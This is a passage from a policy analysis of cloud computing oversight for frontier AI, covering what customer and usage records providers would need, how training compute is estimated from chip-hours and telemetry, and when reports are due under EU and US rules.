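With good records, an investigator can take an internet address and a time from the victim's logs, find the provider that controls the address, and ask who was using it at that time. The provider should be able to give a name, an owner and a means of payment. The server at that address may have cost only a few dollars, so no compute threshold would have led to a report on it.

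The records may still not help an investigator. Some companies and groups that commented on an earlier version of the plan told Commerce that capable hackers would evade the identity checks. A hacker who gives a false name may leave a real payment trail or reuse a cryptocurrency wallet from an earlier attack, but may do neither. The provider may also have deleted the file after the draft's two-year retention period ended.

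The case for a government database is strongest here, because hackers can destroy evidence when they move on, and a search that takes minutes might catch one that a demand for records would miss. But the government would hold the payment details and login times of nearly 200,000 uninvolved businesses to save a few days in a small number of cases.

Expansion by foreign groups is harder to see than any single customer's use. The official needs ownership and usage records over time from several providers, because one group may rent through a Singaporean subsidiary at one company and an Irish subsidiary at another. Three threshold reports a year are too few to show a trend, while most of the 200,000 customer files are irrelevant. With ownership and usage records for just the larger customers, the official could see most of this expansion, but could miss a group that spread its work over many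 small accounts.

Uninvolved customers face some risk even if their records never leave the provider. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology policy think tank ITIF supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but warned that creating and sharing customer information would bring new privacy risks. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, expressed "grave concerns" about the effect on businesses and on internet users who value the security of their data.

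Commerce thought that many providers already collected this information, which would make the added risk smaller. It also asked for comments on whether providers should have to securely delete data they had collected on accounts that turned out to be wholly American. Both groups objected to records that providers would keep, but their objections apply more strongly to a government database, where one breach could expose every provider's customers.

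### Which purpose needs which records?

A government needs few records to learn about frontier training. Egan and Heim want officials to be able to identify the companies at the cutting edge and discuss risks with them. At the invented provider, three reports a year would give officials most of the information they need for this, and files on the forty large customers would give them nearly all of it. Adding files on the payroll companies would not help.

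Export officials need to know who owns every large customer, whether or not it trains anything. A Chinese military supplier that rents 2,000 chips to run an existing model concerns them, although it may never come near 10^26 FLOP. The American rule of November 2026 applies at capacities of about 760 H100 chips or more, so it might require ownership checks on a few hundred of the hypothetical provider's customers instead of forty.

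The provider also needs the answer before it supplies the computing, when a threshold report may not yet exist. But the government does not necessarily need a copy of the files, because the provider can check its customers' owners against the Entity List. This is the US government's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain American goods. The provider can then turn customers away or tell them to get a license. Egan and Heim propose such rules for companies on the list that want above-threshold computing.

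Officials investigating misuse need records of small accounts too. A hacker's account looks like thousands of others until the attack, so the provider cannot decide in advance whose details to keep. This is the main argument for covering all 200,000 customers, and it has little to do with training compute. Investigators usually ask about a particular account, which is an argument for leaving the records with the provider.

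A cloud provider could help governments answer some policy questions without identifying any customers. For example, Heim and colleagues want aggregated usage figures partly so that governments can see how unequally companies and researchers share computing power, and decide whether to fund more of it.

People who disagree about the two designs often have different purposes in mind. In *How to Regulate the Cloud*, Ramzanali (2025) recommends that Congress direct the Bureau of Industry and Security to finish the January 2024 rule but remove the training reports, which is the opposite of a threshold-only system. He cites civil society groups that thought the reports addressed no proven risk and would be impractical to administer. He sees customer identification mainly as a way to reduce misuse of cloud services.

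His choice makes sense for that purpose, but it would be a poor one for learning about frontier AI, because the customer file in the draft has no usage field. Every provider in the country would check foreign customers' identities, but Commerce still would not learn if one of those customers had trained a model with 10^26 FLOP.

### Why a missing report proves little

Suppose an official suspects that a little-known developer has trained a very large model, but no provider has filed a report on it. The developer may have used its own hardware, which no cloud provider can see. It may be American, in which case the 2024 draft would not have required a report. Or the provider may have failed to recognize the run, particularly if the customer disguised it, which Heim and colleagues think is possible with some loss of performance.

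The developer may also have divided its work. If it uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP at each of three providers, it has passed 10^26 in total, but each provider sees only 40 percent of the threshold. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training a large model required chips in one place, which makes a single run hard to divide. But a developer could still change providers between stages of training, or open several accounts with one provider under different names. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information to catch this, though they warn that American antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors.

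Because of these gaps, the absence of a report is reassuring about developers that have no reason to hide a run, but much less so about those that do. Invented figures can illustrate this general pattern. Suppose the official initially thinks it equally likely that the developer carried out such a run or did not, and let *r* be the share of such runs that providers report. If no report arrives, the probability that there was a run is (1 − *r*) / (2 − *r*). With *r* at 95 percent, the probability falls from 50 percent to about 5 percent, and the official can reasonably stop worrying. But a developer that wants to hide will choose its provider and accounts carefully. If providers would report only 20 percent of such developers' runs, the probability falls only to 44 percent.

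Provider-held records can partly fix this problem. An official can ask each large provider whether it served the developer or any company with the same owners. A signed "no" is better evidence than the lack of a report, because the provider has to check its records before answering. The January 2024 draft would also have required each provider to describe, in its yearly certificate, the tools it used to detect large training runs. Commerce would then have known which providers were likely to miss a run, which would have helped it judge how much a missing report meant.

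### What neither design reveals

No combination of these records shows what a model is for or what it can do. Two customers might each use 2 × 10^26 FLOP on the same type of chip, one to build a general chatbot and the other a system for finding weaknesses in software. Their reports could be almost identical apart from the names and dates. Someone has to test the models to find out what they can do, which requires either the developer's cooperation or legal power over the developer.

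Egan and Heim suggest that providers ask customers what they intend to do, but admit that the answers are hard to verify. Cloud companies advertise privacy, and some offer "confidential computing", which prevents even the provider from looking at a customer's data. The arrangement of the chips and the hours of use may suggest whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, but they don't show whether the model is being trained in chemistry.

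Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that providers could not verify what type of data a developer had trained on, or whether it had run a particular safety test, without direct access to the developer's code and data. They hope that confidential computing will eventually let a customer prove such facts without disclosing anything else, but this needs more research.

The amount of compute is also an imperfect guide to danger. Egan and Heim point out that some less advanced models, which need little compute, already raise concerns about biochemical weapons. The developer of such a model would be one of the other 199,960 customers. An official with access to standing records could find the developer's name, owners and card number, but would have no reason to look for them.

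## What must a cloud provider record to notice a crossing?

To notice that a customer has crossed a compute threshold, a cloud provider needs a running total of the chip-hours the customer has used and a way to convert chip-hours into operations. A chip-hour is one chip rented for one hour, and providers already count them for billing. From the total, the provider can work out the largest training run the customer could have done, but it needs more detailed records to find out whether the customer trained anything.

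### From chip-hours to operations

The estimate is a single multiplication:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait. Utilization is the share of that speed the chip reaches.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives the H100's peak speed as close to 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. It puts utilization in language-model training at 20 to 60 percent. Chips lose time waiting for data and for earlier calculations to finish.

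At 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, one H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Reaching a threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A customer with 20,000 chips would need about 145 days. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) gives an equivalent example of 48,000 H100s running for 60 days. At the paper's assumed price of $5 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $350 million. Any provider would notice an order that large, but it could easily not know on which day the customer's operations passed the threshold.

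The number of H100 chip-hours needed to reach 10^26 FLOP depends heavily on utilization and precision:

| Utilization | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the physical limit) | 28 million | 14 million |
| 60% | 46 million | 23 million |
| 40% | 69 million | 35 million |
| 20% | 139 million | 69 million |

The top row is the most useful for a provider with only billing data, because it doesn't require guessing how efficient the customer's software is. A customer that rented fewer than 28 million chip-hours cannot have performed 10^26 operations at 16-bit precision, even if every chip ran at full speed the whole time. An invoice doesn't show the precision, so a cautious provider would use 14 million. For the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, all these figures are ten times smaller.

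Above the minimum, a provider can conclude much less from billing data. A customer that rented 50 million chip-hours might have performed 3.6 × 10^25 operations if it used 16-bit numbers at 20 percent utilization, or 2.2 × 10^26 if it used 8-bit numbers at 60 percent. When several number formats share the same chips and nobody can separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest format, which may overstate the total. That is reasonable if missing a large run is worse than a false alarm. But they also describe 16-bit training as the industry standard, at least publicly, so the assumption would double the estimate for many customers.

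Developers can check the figure using the model's size and the amount of training data. Processing one token (a word or piece of a word) takes about two operations for each of the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Working out how to adjust them takes about four more per parameter. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, this formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

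A cloud provider can't use this method, because it knows neither the size of the model nor the amount of text. A regulator that had both estimates could compare them. Erben and colleagues say the two usually agree within a factor of two, and they would treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. A regulator could therefore use a provider's estimate to catch a developer that declared a tenth of its real compute, but not to tell whether a run used 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

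Part of the difficulty is deciding which operations to count. To save memory, developers often have chips discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the operations without these repeats "model FLOP" and all the operations the chips perform "hardware FLOP". If the chips repeat the whole first pass through the model, they perform about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, or a third more. A run of 9 × 10^25 model FLOP would then take 1.2 × 10^26 hardware FLOP, so lawmakers who set a threshold of 10^26 have to specify which count they mean.

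### What each layer of records adds

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 145 days. It spends the first half on experiments and failed attempts, then trains its final model on all the chips for 70 days. The more detailed the records the provider consults, the better it can estimate how much compute that final run used.

| Records consulted | What the provider learns | Estimate of the largest run |
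|---|---|---|
| Billing and reservations | 20,000 chips for 145 days | At most 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 16-bit precision, or 5 × 10^26 at 8-bit |
| Job logs as well | One job, with restarts, occupied all the chips for 70 days | At most 1.2 × 10^26 at 16-bit; about 4.8 × 10^25 at an assumed 40% utilization |
| Chip telemetry as well | The chips averaged 35% of their peak 16-bit speed | About 4.2 × 10^25 |
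| Code and data as well | Exactly what ran, and on what data | A close count, plus the type of model |

Billing and reservation records contain the type and number of chips, the hours, and often the start and end dates the customer agreed to in advance. Heim and colleagues found that providers bill on-demand machines in units ranging from a second to an hour, and reserved machines by the day or month. A provider can use a reservation to calculate the most compute a customer could have used, but not how much of that time the chips were idle, because it charges for reserved chips whether or not the customer uses them.

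Job accounting logs come from a scheduler, such as Slurm, which decides which jobs run on which machines of a cluster. For each job, a scheduler can record the account, the machines, and the start and end times, so the provider can subtract idle hours and separate a long run from many short experiments. But interruptions may cause a long training run to appear in the log as many restarts that someone has to join together. Erben and colleagues estimate that something breaks about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. On many rented clusters, the customer operates the scheduler, so the provider may not have these logs.

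Telemetry is the readings that machines produce about their own condition, such as power draw, temperature, memory use and network traffic. Providers collect much of it for each cluster to keep the machines working, and some also collect it from individual chips. With suitable readings, a provider can measure utilization instead of assuming it. But the standard "GPU utilization" counter gives only the share of time a chip is active, so it can stay near 100 percent while the chip performs arithmetic at 40 percent of its peak speed. Power draw is an imperfect substitute because it doesn't rise in proportion to the number of operations.

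A provider could answer nearly every remaining question from the customer's code and data, but providers normally can't see these. Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable to require direct access.

Providers differ in how long they keep these records. Heim and colleagues found that companies generally keep customer records for as long as a law or business purpose requires, with different policies for different kinds of data. Billing records probably last longest, since companies need them for accounting and disputes. Detailed telemetry takes up a lot of storage and soon stops being useful for maintenance. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each producing nine readings per second, would generate more than two trillion readings in 145 days, so a provider has good reason to delete or summarize them. Erben and colleagues advise regulators to accept averages for the cluster instead of logs for every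 chip.

A government that wants to use telemetry to estimate the compute used in old runs would therefore have to order providers to keep telemetry they might otherwise delete. It probably wouldn't need such an order if billing data were enough.

### Why usage is not a training run

In the example, the customer used about 10^26 FLOP in total, but its largest run took less than half of that. Such a gap is normal. Egan and Heim note that developers try many versions of a model before the final one, so total use could be two to four times that of the final run. If a law sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP but the provider applies it to the customer's total, the provider will report customers whose final runs took only 2.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

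At 40 percent utilization, a chatbot company that trains no models would also cross the threshold if it rented 8,000 H100s for a year. The biggest AI companies would cross it repeatedly. A customer with the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025, would pass 69 million chip-hours in about 41 hours. An alert every two days would not tell officials when OpenAI is training its next model.

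A running total is much more useful for smaller and less familiar customers. If an unfamiliar company uses 69 million chip-hours, officials may well want to know, whether it is training a model or running one. Egan and Heim expected in 2023 that nearly all customers would fall either far below the threshold or well above it, in which case an error of a factor of two would rarely matter. Their expectation seems fair for training runs, given what they cost, but less convincing for total use. A chatbot business can grow gradually from 1,000 chips to 10,000, and at some point it will be close to the threshold.

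Egan and Heim proposed that providers set warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. The customer with 20,000 chips would reach these on about day 72 and day 116. A customer with 100,000 chips would cross the threshold on day 29, less than six days after the 80 percent warning. A provider that added up usage only for monthly invoices could miss both warnings and the crossing, so providers need to update the total daily, at least for their largest customers.

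Billing data cannot connect operations to a particular model, especially if a developer trains it in stages over many months. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a secure processor to each chip to make this connection. The processor would count the computation behind every intermediate result and pass the count along with the result as a "receipt". Someone could then trace the receipts back from the finished model to its random starting point and add up the operations, counting each only once. This would measure what a training threshold is meant to measure, but it would need new hardware for every chip involved, whereas billing systems already exist.

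### Telling training from other work

Without new hardware, a provider can try to recognize training from its physical effects. When a finished model answers a question, the chips only run data forward through it. During training, they also work backward through the model to calculate corrections, then update its parameters. The chips in a training cluster have to exchange results at each step, so they tend to speed up and slow down together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites Meta's account of training Llama 3.1, in which power use across the data center instantly jumped by tens of megawatts.

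Network traffic gives further clues. Heim and Egan expect a training cluster to exchange large amounts of data internally, in a repeating pattern, with little going in or out. A cluster that runs a chatbot sends a steady flow of small messages to many outside addresses, often with less traffic at night.

Researchers have built programs, called classifiers, that learn such differences from examples. Heim and colleagues reported in 2024 that earlier classifiers had told ten designs of AI model apart with about 95 percent accuracy. They doubted that this accuracy would carry over to commercial data centers, because researchers had mostly generated the examples themselves, on a few types of machine. They also warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error could mean a false report to a regulator.

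The results have since improved. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine counters that are standard on Nvidia chips, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Reading each counter once a second did not measurably slow the work. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, covering training, the use of finished AI models, and other work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier was 98.2 percent accurate at telling whether a chip was training a model. It recognized 98.9 percent of the training and mistook 3.06 percent of the non-training work for training.

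The low overhead matters as much as the accuracy. An earlier method that read more detailed counters made the monitored work at least 13 times slower, according to Rahman and Tajdari, which no commercial customer would accept.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a chip's power draw to identify its workload. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, use of a finished model, and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on language models that were not in its training data. The easiest moment to recognize was the parameter update, when the chip spends most of its time moving data and draws less power.

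A cloud provider that suspects a customer can usually trust its own counters, because the customer doesn't control the system that reads them. An inspector who suspects the provider can rely on those counters much less, since whoever runs the data center could falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp designed their probe for that case, but someone would have to install and guard it. Ordinary telemetry is more practical for a law under which providers report their customers.

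Two papers from autumn 2026 take other approaches. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks five-second stretches of a chip's electric current against what the operator says the chip is doing. It compares this method with a classifier that has to learn from labeled examples of training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the rhythm of a large training run in the power draw of an entire data center that is also running smaller jobs. A single meter outside the building would be far simpler than thousands of probes, but the paper tested the idea only on artificially generated data.

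All of this work was done at a much smaller scale than a frontier run. Rahman and Tajdari's machines had at most eight chips, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. Tens of thousands of chips working in sync may be easier to recognize than eight, but a commercial cluster also has more varied customers, software and faults. Both pairs found that some training is harder to detect when it is deliberately disguised.

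False alarms are a problem even with honest customers. If only three of the hypothetical provider's 200,000 customers train anything, and all three cross the threshold, testing each of the others once at an error rate of 3.06 percent would wrongly flag about 6,100 of them. If the provider first used billing data to exclude everyone but the forty large customers, one round of tests would wrongly flag about one. Daily tests would produce some 400 false alarms a year if the errors were random. But the errors would probably recur, since a job that resembles training today is likely to resemble it tomorrow, and the provider would keep flagging the same few customers until someone asked them what they were running.

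In the procedure that Heim and colleagues suggest, the provider lists which of its clusters could train a frontier model and asks the customers who rent them to declare what they are running. It then checks the declarations with a classifier and contacts the customer if the result is unclear, so that a classifier's error can be corrected before it leads to a report.

A harder problem is that training increasingly resembles ordinary use of a model. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt problems and learn from the results, or by having one model write training text for another. Chips do the same work when generating these attempts and texts as when answering customers' questions. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to updating a model's parameters, unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. A provider that measures only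 power and temperature can't apply this definition, however accurate its classifier, and would have to rely on the developer's account.

### A running total or a count of chips

A law can avoid much of this accounting by replacing the cumulative trigger, a total of operations over time, with a capacity trigger, a limit on the computing power a customer has at one moment. The American export rule of November 2026 sets a capacity trigger at about 760 H100s.

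A provider applies a capacity trigger by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed. It can do this before signing the contract, without knowing the utilization, the duration or the customer's past usage. To apply a cumulative trigger, it has to keep a usage history for each customer and choose a utilization figure, which the customer may dispute.

Capacity is a poor guide to training compute, though. At 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a reporting law with a limit that low would cover many customers that never approach the threshold. A higher limit would still cover customers that rent many chips briefly. A customer that rents 10,000 chips for a weekend uses only 480,000 chip-hours, less than 1 percent of what is needed to cross the threshold.

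*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends measuring total compute for rules about training runs and capacity for limits on what a customer may rent. A provider can also count chips to reduce its own work. Even at full speed and 8-bit precision, 1,600 H100s need about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP. If the law counts operations over one year, the provider needs running totals only for customers that at some point hold more than about 1,600 H100s. It would not need one for the drug company with its 64 chips.

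### The smallest record that works

For each customer that could cross, the provider needs a customer key, a running total and a reset rule.

The customer key is an identifier that stays the same from month to month. It can be an arbitrary number, as long as the provider can match it to a name when a report is due.

The provider should keep the running total in operations, not just chip-hours, because newer chips perform more operations per hour than older ones. It could store both the highest possible total and the likely one. An entry might show that customer 0417 has used 52 million H100-hours in the past year, which means at most 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP and probably about 7.5 × 10^25. That customer would be past the 50 percent warning and close to the next.

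The law also has to set the utilization figure used to calculate the likely total. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* would let providers use a default when they can't measure utilization. If each provider chose its own default, one might report a customer at 46 million chip-hours while another might wait until 139 million.

The reset rule determines when old usage stops counting. Banks have an easier task because they add up a customer's cash over a single business day, while a training run lasts for months. If providers never reset the total, a business that steadily rents 800 chips will cross the threshold after about ten years without doing anything notable. If they reset it every January, a 145-day run that begins in mid-October will be split in half, and neither half will reach the threshold.

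A rolling period avoids that split. Each day the provider adds the latest usage and drops the oldest. The length of the period then determines how many chips a customer can use continuously before it crosses:

| Rolling period | Average H100s needed to reach 10^26 FLOP (16-bit, 40% utilization) | Would the provider notice 20,000 chips running for 145 days? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About 32,000 | No |
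| 6 months | About 16,000 | Yes |
| 12 months | About 8,000 | Yes |

A twelve-month total seems safest, because Erben and colleagues say that leading training runs usually last two to four months and are unlikely ever to exceed a year. However, the provider will also report more customers that only run finished models. It needs 365 daily figures for each customer and each type of chip, and it can delete each figure after a year unless an auditor needs it for longer. The records for the hypothetical provider's forty large customers would fit in a small spreadsheet.

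The law must also specify what happens to a customer's compute total after a report. If the total resets to zero, the largest AI companies will trigger a new report every few days. If it doesn't reset, the provider needs a rule to avoid reporting the same customer every day.

An auditor could check these records without reading anything about the customers' work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests comparing the jobs on record with the total number of chip-hours billed. If the provider billed 900 million chip-hours but its records account for only 800 million, the records are missing some usage. The paper also suggests having providers submit each covered customer's total twice a year, to the government or to approved auditors. That would be a standing record of usage, which a threshold report doesn't require.

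This minimal set is enough for a law that applies to a customer's total use, and it leaves out job logs, telemetry, internet addresses and payment details. If the law applies only to training runs, the provider also needs a declaration from the customer and some way to check it. A law based on total use therefore requires less monitoring, but it produces more reports on companies that aren't training models.

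Identifying the customer is harder than adding up its compute. A total kept for each account misses use spread over several accounts or providers. The provider therefore has to total use by company, including subsidiaries, and Heim and colleagues list reliably linking accounts to real people and organizations among the problems still to solve. To make those links, a provider still needs identity records, including names, owners and payment details, even for accounts that look small on their own.

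## Should a report come before, during or after the run?

The best time to report depends on who is reporting. A developer can report a very large training run a week or two before the run starts, because the developer has settled the design and committed the chips by then. A cloud provider usually knows only what the customer has reserved until the customer crosses the threshold. Exact figures are available only after training ends, and it is often unclear when that is.

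### One run, from contract to release

Suppose a developer signs a contract on January 10 to rent 60,000 H100 chips for 145 days. On March 1 it starts pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. At 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, the chips perform about 2.07 × 10^24 operations (FLOP) a day. The run passes 10^25 FLOP on about day 5 and 10^26 on about day 48, and ends at 3 × 10^26. The developer then extends the rental by 60 days for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from the results. It releases the model on October 1.

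| Date | Computing so far | What a report could tell officials | What officials could still influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 10: contract signed | None | The developer's intentions, or the provider's reservation | The whole project |
| February 19: design and chips committed | Small experiments only | A good estimate of the run's size and dates | Security and testing plans |
| March 6, day 5 | 10^25 | Training has passed the European threshold | The remaining 97 percent of pre-training |
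| April 18, day 48 | 10^26 | The customer has used this much computing | The remaining two-thirds |
| May 3, day 63: 15 days after the crossing | 1.3 × 10^26 | The same, two weeks late | The remaining 57 percent |
| July 24, day 145: pre-training ends | 3 × 10^26 | An accurate figure for pre-training | Later training, and tests before release |
| October 1, day 214: release | 4.2 × 10^26 | The full total and the test results | Mainly how people may use the model |

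A developer can keep training after filing any of the reports discussed below, because none of them is a request for permission. An early report mainly gives officials time to ask about security and testing. Security questions are especially urgent because developers save copies of a model as they train it. A thief who took a copy on day 100, with six weeks of the run left, would have a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

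### Before the run

Erben and colleagues describe how a developer's knowledge improves as training approaches. Three to twelve months before training, the developer knows the maximum compute it could use but little about the model. One to three months before, it has a design and a rough idea of its data needs. Small experiments two to six weeks before make the estimate more reliable, and in the last two weeks the developer settles the configuration and commits the chips. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring notice at this last stage, before the main expense begins, although this leaves regulators little time to prepare.

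A notice filed before the run could give the size of the cluster, its expected utilization, and the shortest and longest likely duration. Erben and colleagues also mention a proposal that developers predict how their models will perform on tests before fully training them. If the predictions turned out badly wrong, officials would have a reason to demand more safeguards.

The European Union's AI Act gives developers two weeks to report, and that period can start before the model exists. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the two weeks begin when the model meets the threshold or when "it becomes known" that it will.

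Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total compute for a run before pre-training starts, since large runs require planning and an advance allocation of chips. If the estimate is above the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, they must keep monitoring actual and expected compute use in case the total will cross the threshold after all. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

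If the developer in the example first learns that it will cross the threshold when it commits the chips on February 19, its notice is due by March 5, day 4 of the run. If it learns this only when it completes its first estimate on February 28, the notice is due by March 14, eight days after the crossing. But its planned run is thirty times the European threshold, so it almost certainly expected to cross when it signed the January contract, and the Commission could reasonably argue that the two weeks began then. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold, could honestly remain unsure for much longer. The rule therefore tends to give the earliest warning of the largest runs, which is a considerable advantage.

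The notification must state the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how it was estimated. The Commission accepts a 30 percent margin of error, so a reported 2.3 × 10^25 could mean anything from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25. The margin hardly matters for the run in the example, because that whole range is above the threshold. For estimates between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the margin leaves it unclear whether the model will cross the threshold.

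In September 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American developers file quarterly notices of training runs planned for the next six months. Under the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the notices would have been due on January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15. Developers would then have had 30 days to answer Commerce's questions, 14 days to complete an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify an answer.

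If the developer in the example settled its plans by October 15, officials would hear of the run four and a half months before it started. If it decided on January 20, just after a filing date, the next notice would be due on April 15, when the run would be on day 45 and 93 percent of the way to the threshold. Quarterly filing is easy to plan for, but the warning can come late when a company moves quickly.

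A developer may also cancel a planned run because an experiment fails or a rival releases something better, which leaves officials with a report about a model that will never exist. Under the September proposal, the developer would still have had to send a short email each quarter confirming that it had nothing to report, for seven quarters after the one its notice covered.

A run that grows beyond its original plan is a more serious problem. Suppose the developer plans to stop at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, on about day 39, but continues for another 20 days because the model is still improving. The run ends at about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a rule based only on the original plan would not cover it. The European duty to keep monitoring deals with this, if the developer complies.

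Planning reports also contain a company's most sensitive information, since the size and dates of a run suggest when its next product will appear and how ambitious it is. This is another reason to wait until the developer has committed the chips. A notice six months ahead exposes more unfinished plans, many of which will change.

A cloud provider can't do much to check these plans. The January contract reserves about 209 million chip-hours, which is enough to cross the threshold, but the provider can't tell from the contract whether the customer will train anything.

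### At the crossing

The crossing is the only one of these points that a provider can establish from its own meters, and the date it calculates depends on the utilization it assumes. A provider that assumed 60 percent utilization would report the customer in the example on day 32, when the chips had actually performed about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. One that assumed 20 percent would not report until day 96, when they had performed 2 × 10^26.

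The customer's run is three times the threshold, so both providers would report it before it ended. But for a run of 1.1 × 10^26, whether officials received a report would depend on the assumption. The second provider would calculate only 5.5 × 10^25 and file nothing. The first would wrongly report a run that stopped at 9 × 10^25. An early warning level would help, but officials would have to accept some reports on customers who never crossed the threshold.

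The legal definition of compute can also change the date on which a run crosses the threshold. The European Commission lets developers leave out calculations that chips repeat to save memory, but a provider's meters normally include them. If those repeats add a third to the work, a run that reaches 10^26 operations on the provider's meters on day 48 will reach it on the developer's count on about day 64, and both dates could be correct.

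A report triggered by crossing the threshold often arrives after the run has ended if the run's total is just above the threshold. A run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations would finish on day 51, but a report due 15 days after the crossing might not arrive until day 63. If *T* is the threshold and *R* is the number of operations the chips perform each day, a report filed *d* days after the crossing arrives during the run only if the run's total exceeds *T* + *dR*.

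With 60,000 chips and a 15-day limit, that total is about 1.3 × 10^26. With 500,000 chips, it is about 3.6 × 10^26, because the faster cluster crosses the threshold on day 6 and can perform another 2.6 × 10^26 operations before the report is due. It would complete the 3 × 10^26 run in 17 days. A 15-day deadline therefore becomes less useful as clusters grow, even if the threshold stays the same.

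The Department of Commerce's January 2024 draft gave cloud companies 15 days to report, counted from when a covered transaction occurred or when the company had "knowledge" that one had occurred, rather than from a meter reading. The draft covered proposed transactions as well as completed ones, so if the January contract described the planned model, the report would have been due by January 25, five weeks before training.

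If the contract mentioned only chips and the provider learned about the training on April 18, when its meters showed that the run had crossed the threshold, the report would have been due on May 3. The provider could have reported the same run before it started or more than two months into it, depending on what the customer disclosed.

Providers could not safely avoid asking. In its explanation of the draft in the Federal Register (2024), Commerce described it as a violation for a provider not to report a transaction it "knows or should know" of. It is hard to decide what a provider should infer from a reservation. Officials could argue that anyone who rents out 60,000 chips for five months should suspect a large training run. Providers might then report every very large reservation to be safe, including many for chatbots.

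The draft had separate deadlines for foreign resellers. A reseller had 15 days to report to its American provider, and the provider had to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. The 30 days started with the transaction even if the reseller found out later, so the provider's deadline could have passed before the reseller's report arrived. Providers also had 15 days to answer follow-up questions and 15 days to correct an error after learning of it.

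The duty to correct applied to reports that were inaccurate "when filed". A report filed in January would have given an estimated number of operations and expected dates. If the customer later decided to double the run, the estimate would still have been accurate when filed, so the draft seems not to have required an update. Commerce could have asked for one, but only if it had reason to think the plan had changed.

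### After the run

On day 145, the developer can report exactly how long pre-training took and how much computing it used. Officials can ask for tests of the finished model, which they can't do in January. But it is too late for them to influence how the developer protects the model during training, and the developer may already be using it internally.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require their main public disclosures later, at the model's release. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) describes duties that developers must meet before or when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The New York act has the same timing. Governor Hochul signed its final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the text is in the New York State Senate's *S.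 8828*.

Under the New York act, every frontier developer's release report must include the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The report doesn't have to include the amount of compute or the dates of the training run, so readers would still have to estimate the run's size.

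Release is also a poor substitute for completion, because the developer chooses when it happens. In the example, release comes ten weeks after completion, but a company might use a model internally for a year before releasing it. The New York act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Every three months, or on another schedule they agree on with the state, large developers must still send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

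New York also requires a filing before training. To develop a frontier model in the state, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file, which it must renew every two years or when ownership of the model or other important details change. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so officials know whom to call about a run, but it need not mention any particular run.

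Both states require faster reports when something goes wrong. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* puts California's deadline for reporting a critical safety incident at 15 days. In New York, a developer must report within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred, and within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the New York act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, this definition excludes the unfinished model in the example until day 48, so an accident on day 30 might not have to be reported.

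| Rule | Who files? | What starts the duty? | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer | Training passes 10^25 FLOP, or the developer knows it will | At most two weeks |
| US proposal, September 2024 | American developer | A run above 10^26 operations, current or planned within six months | Quarterly notice; 30 days for answers, 14 to complete a filing, 7 for clarifications |
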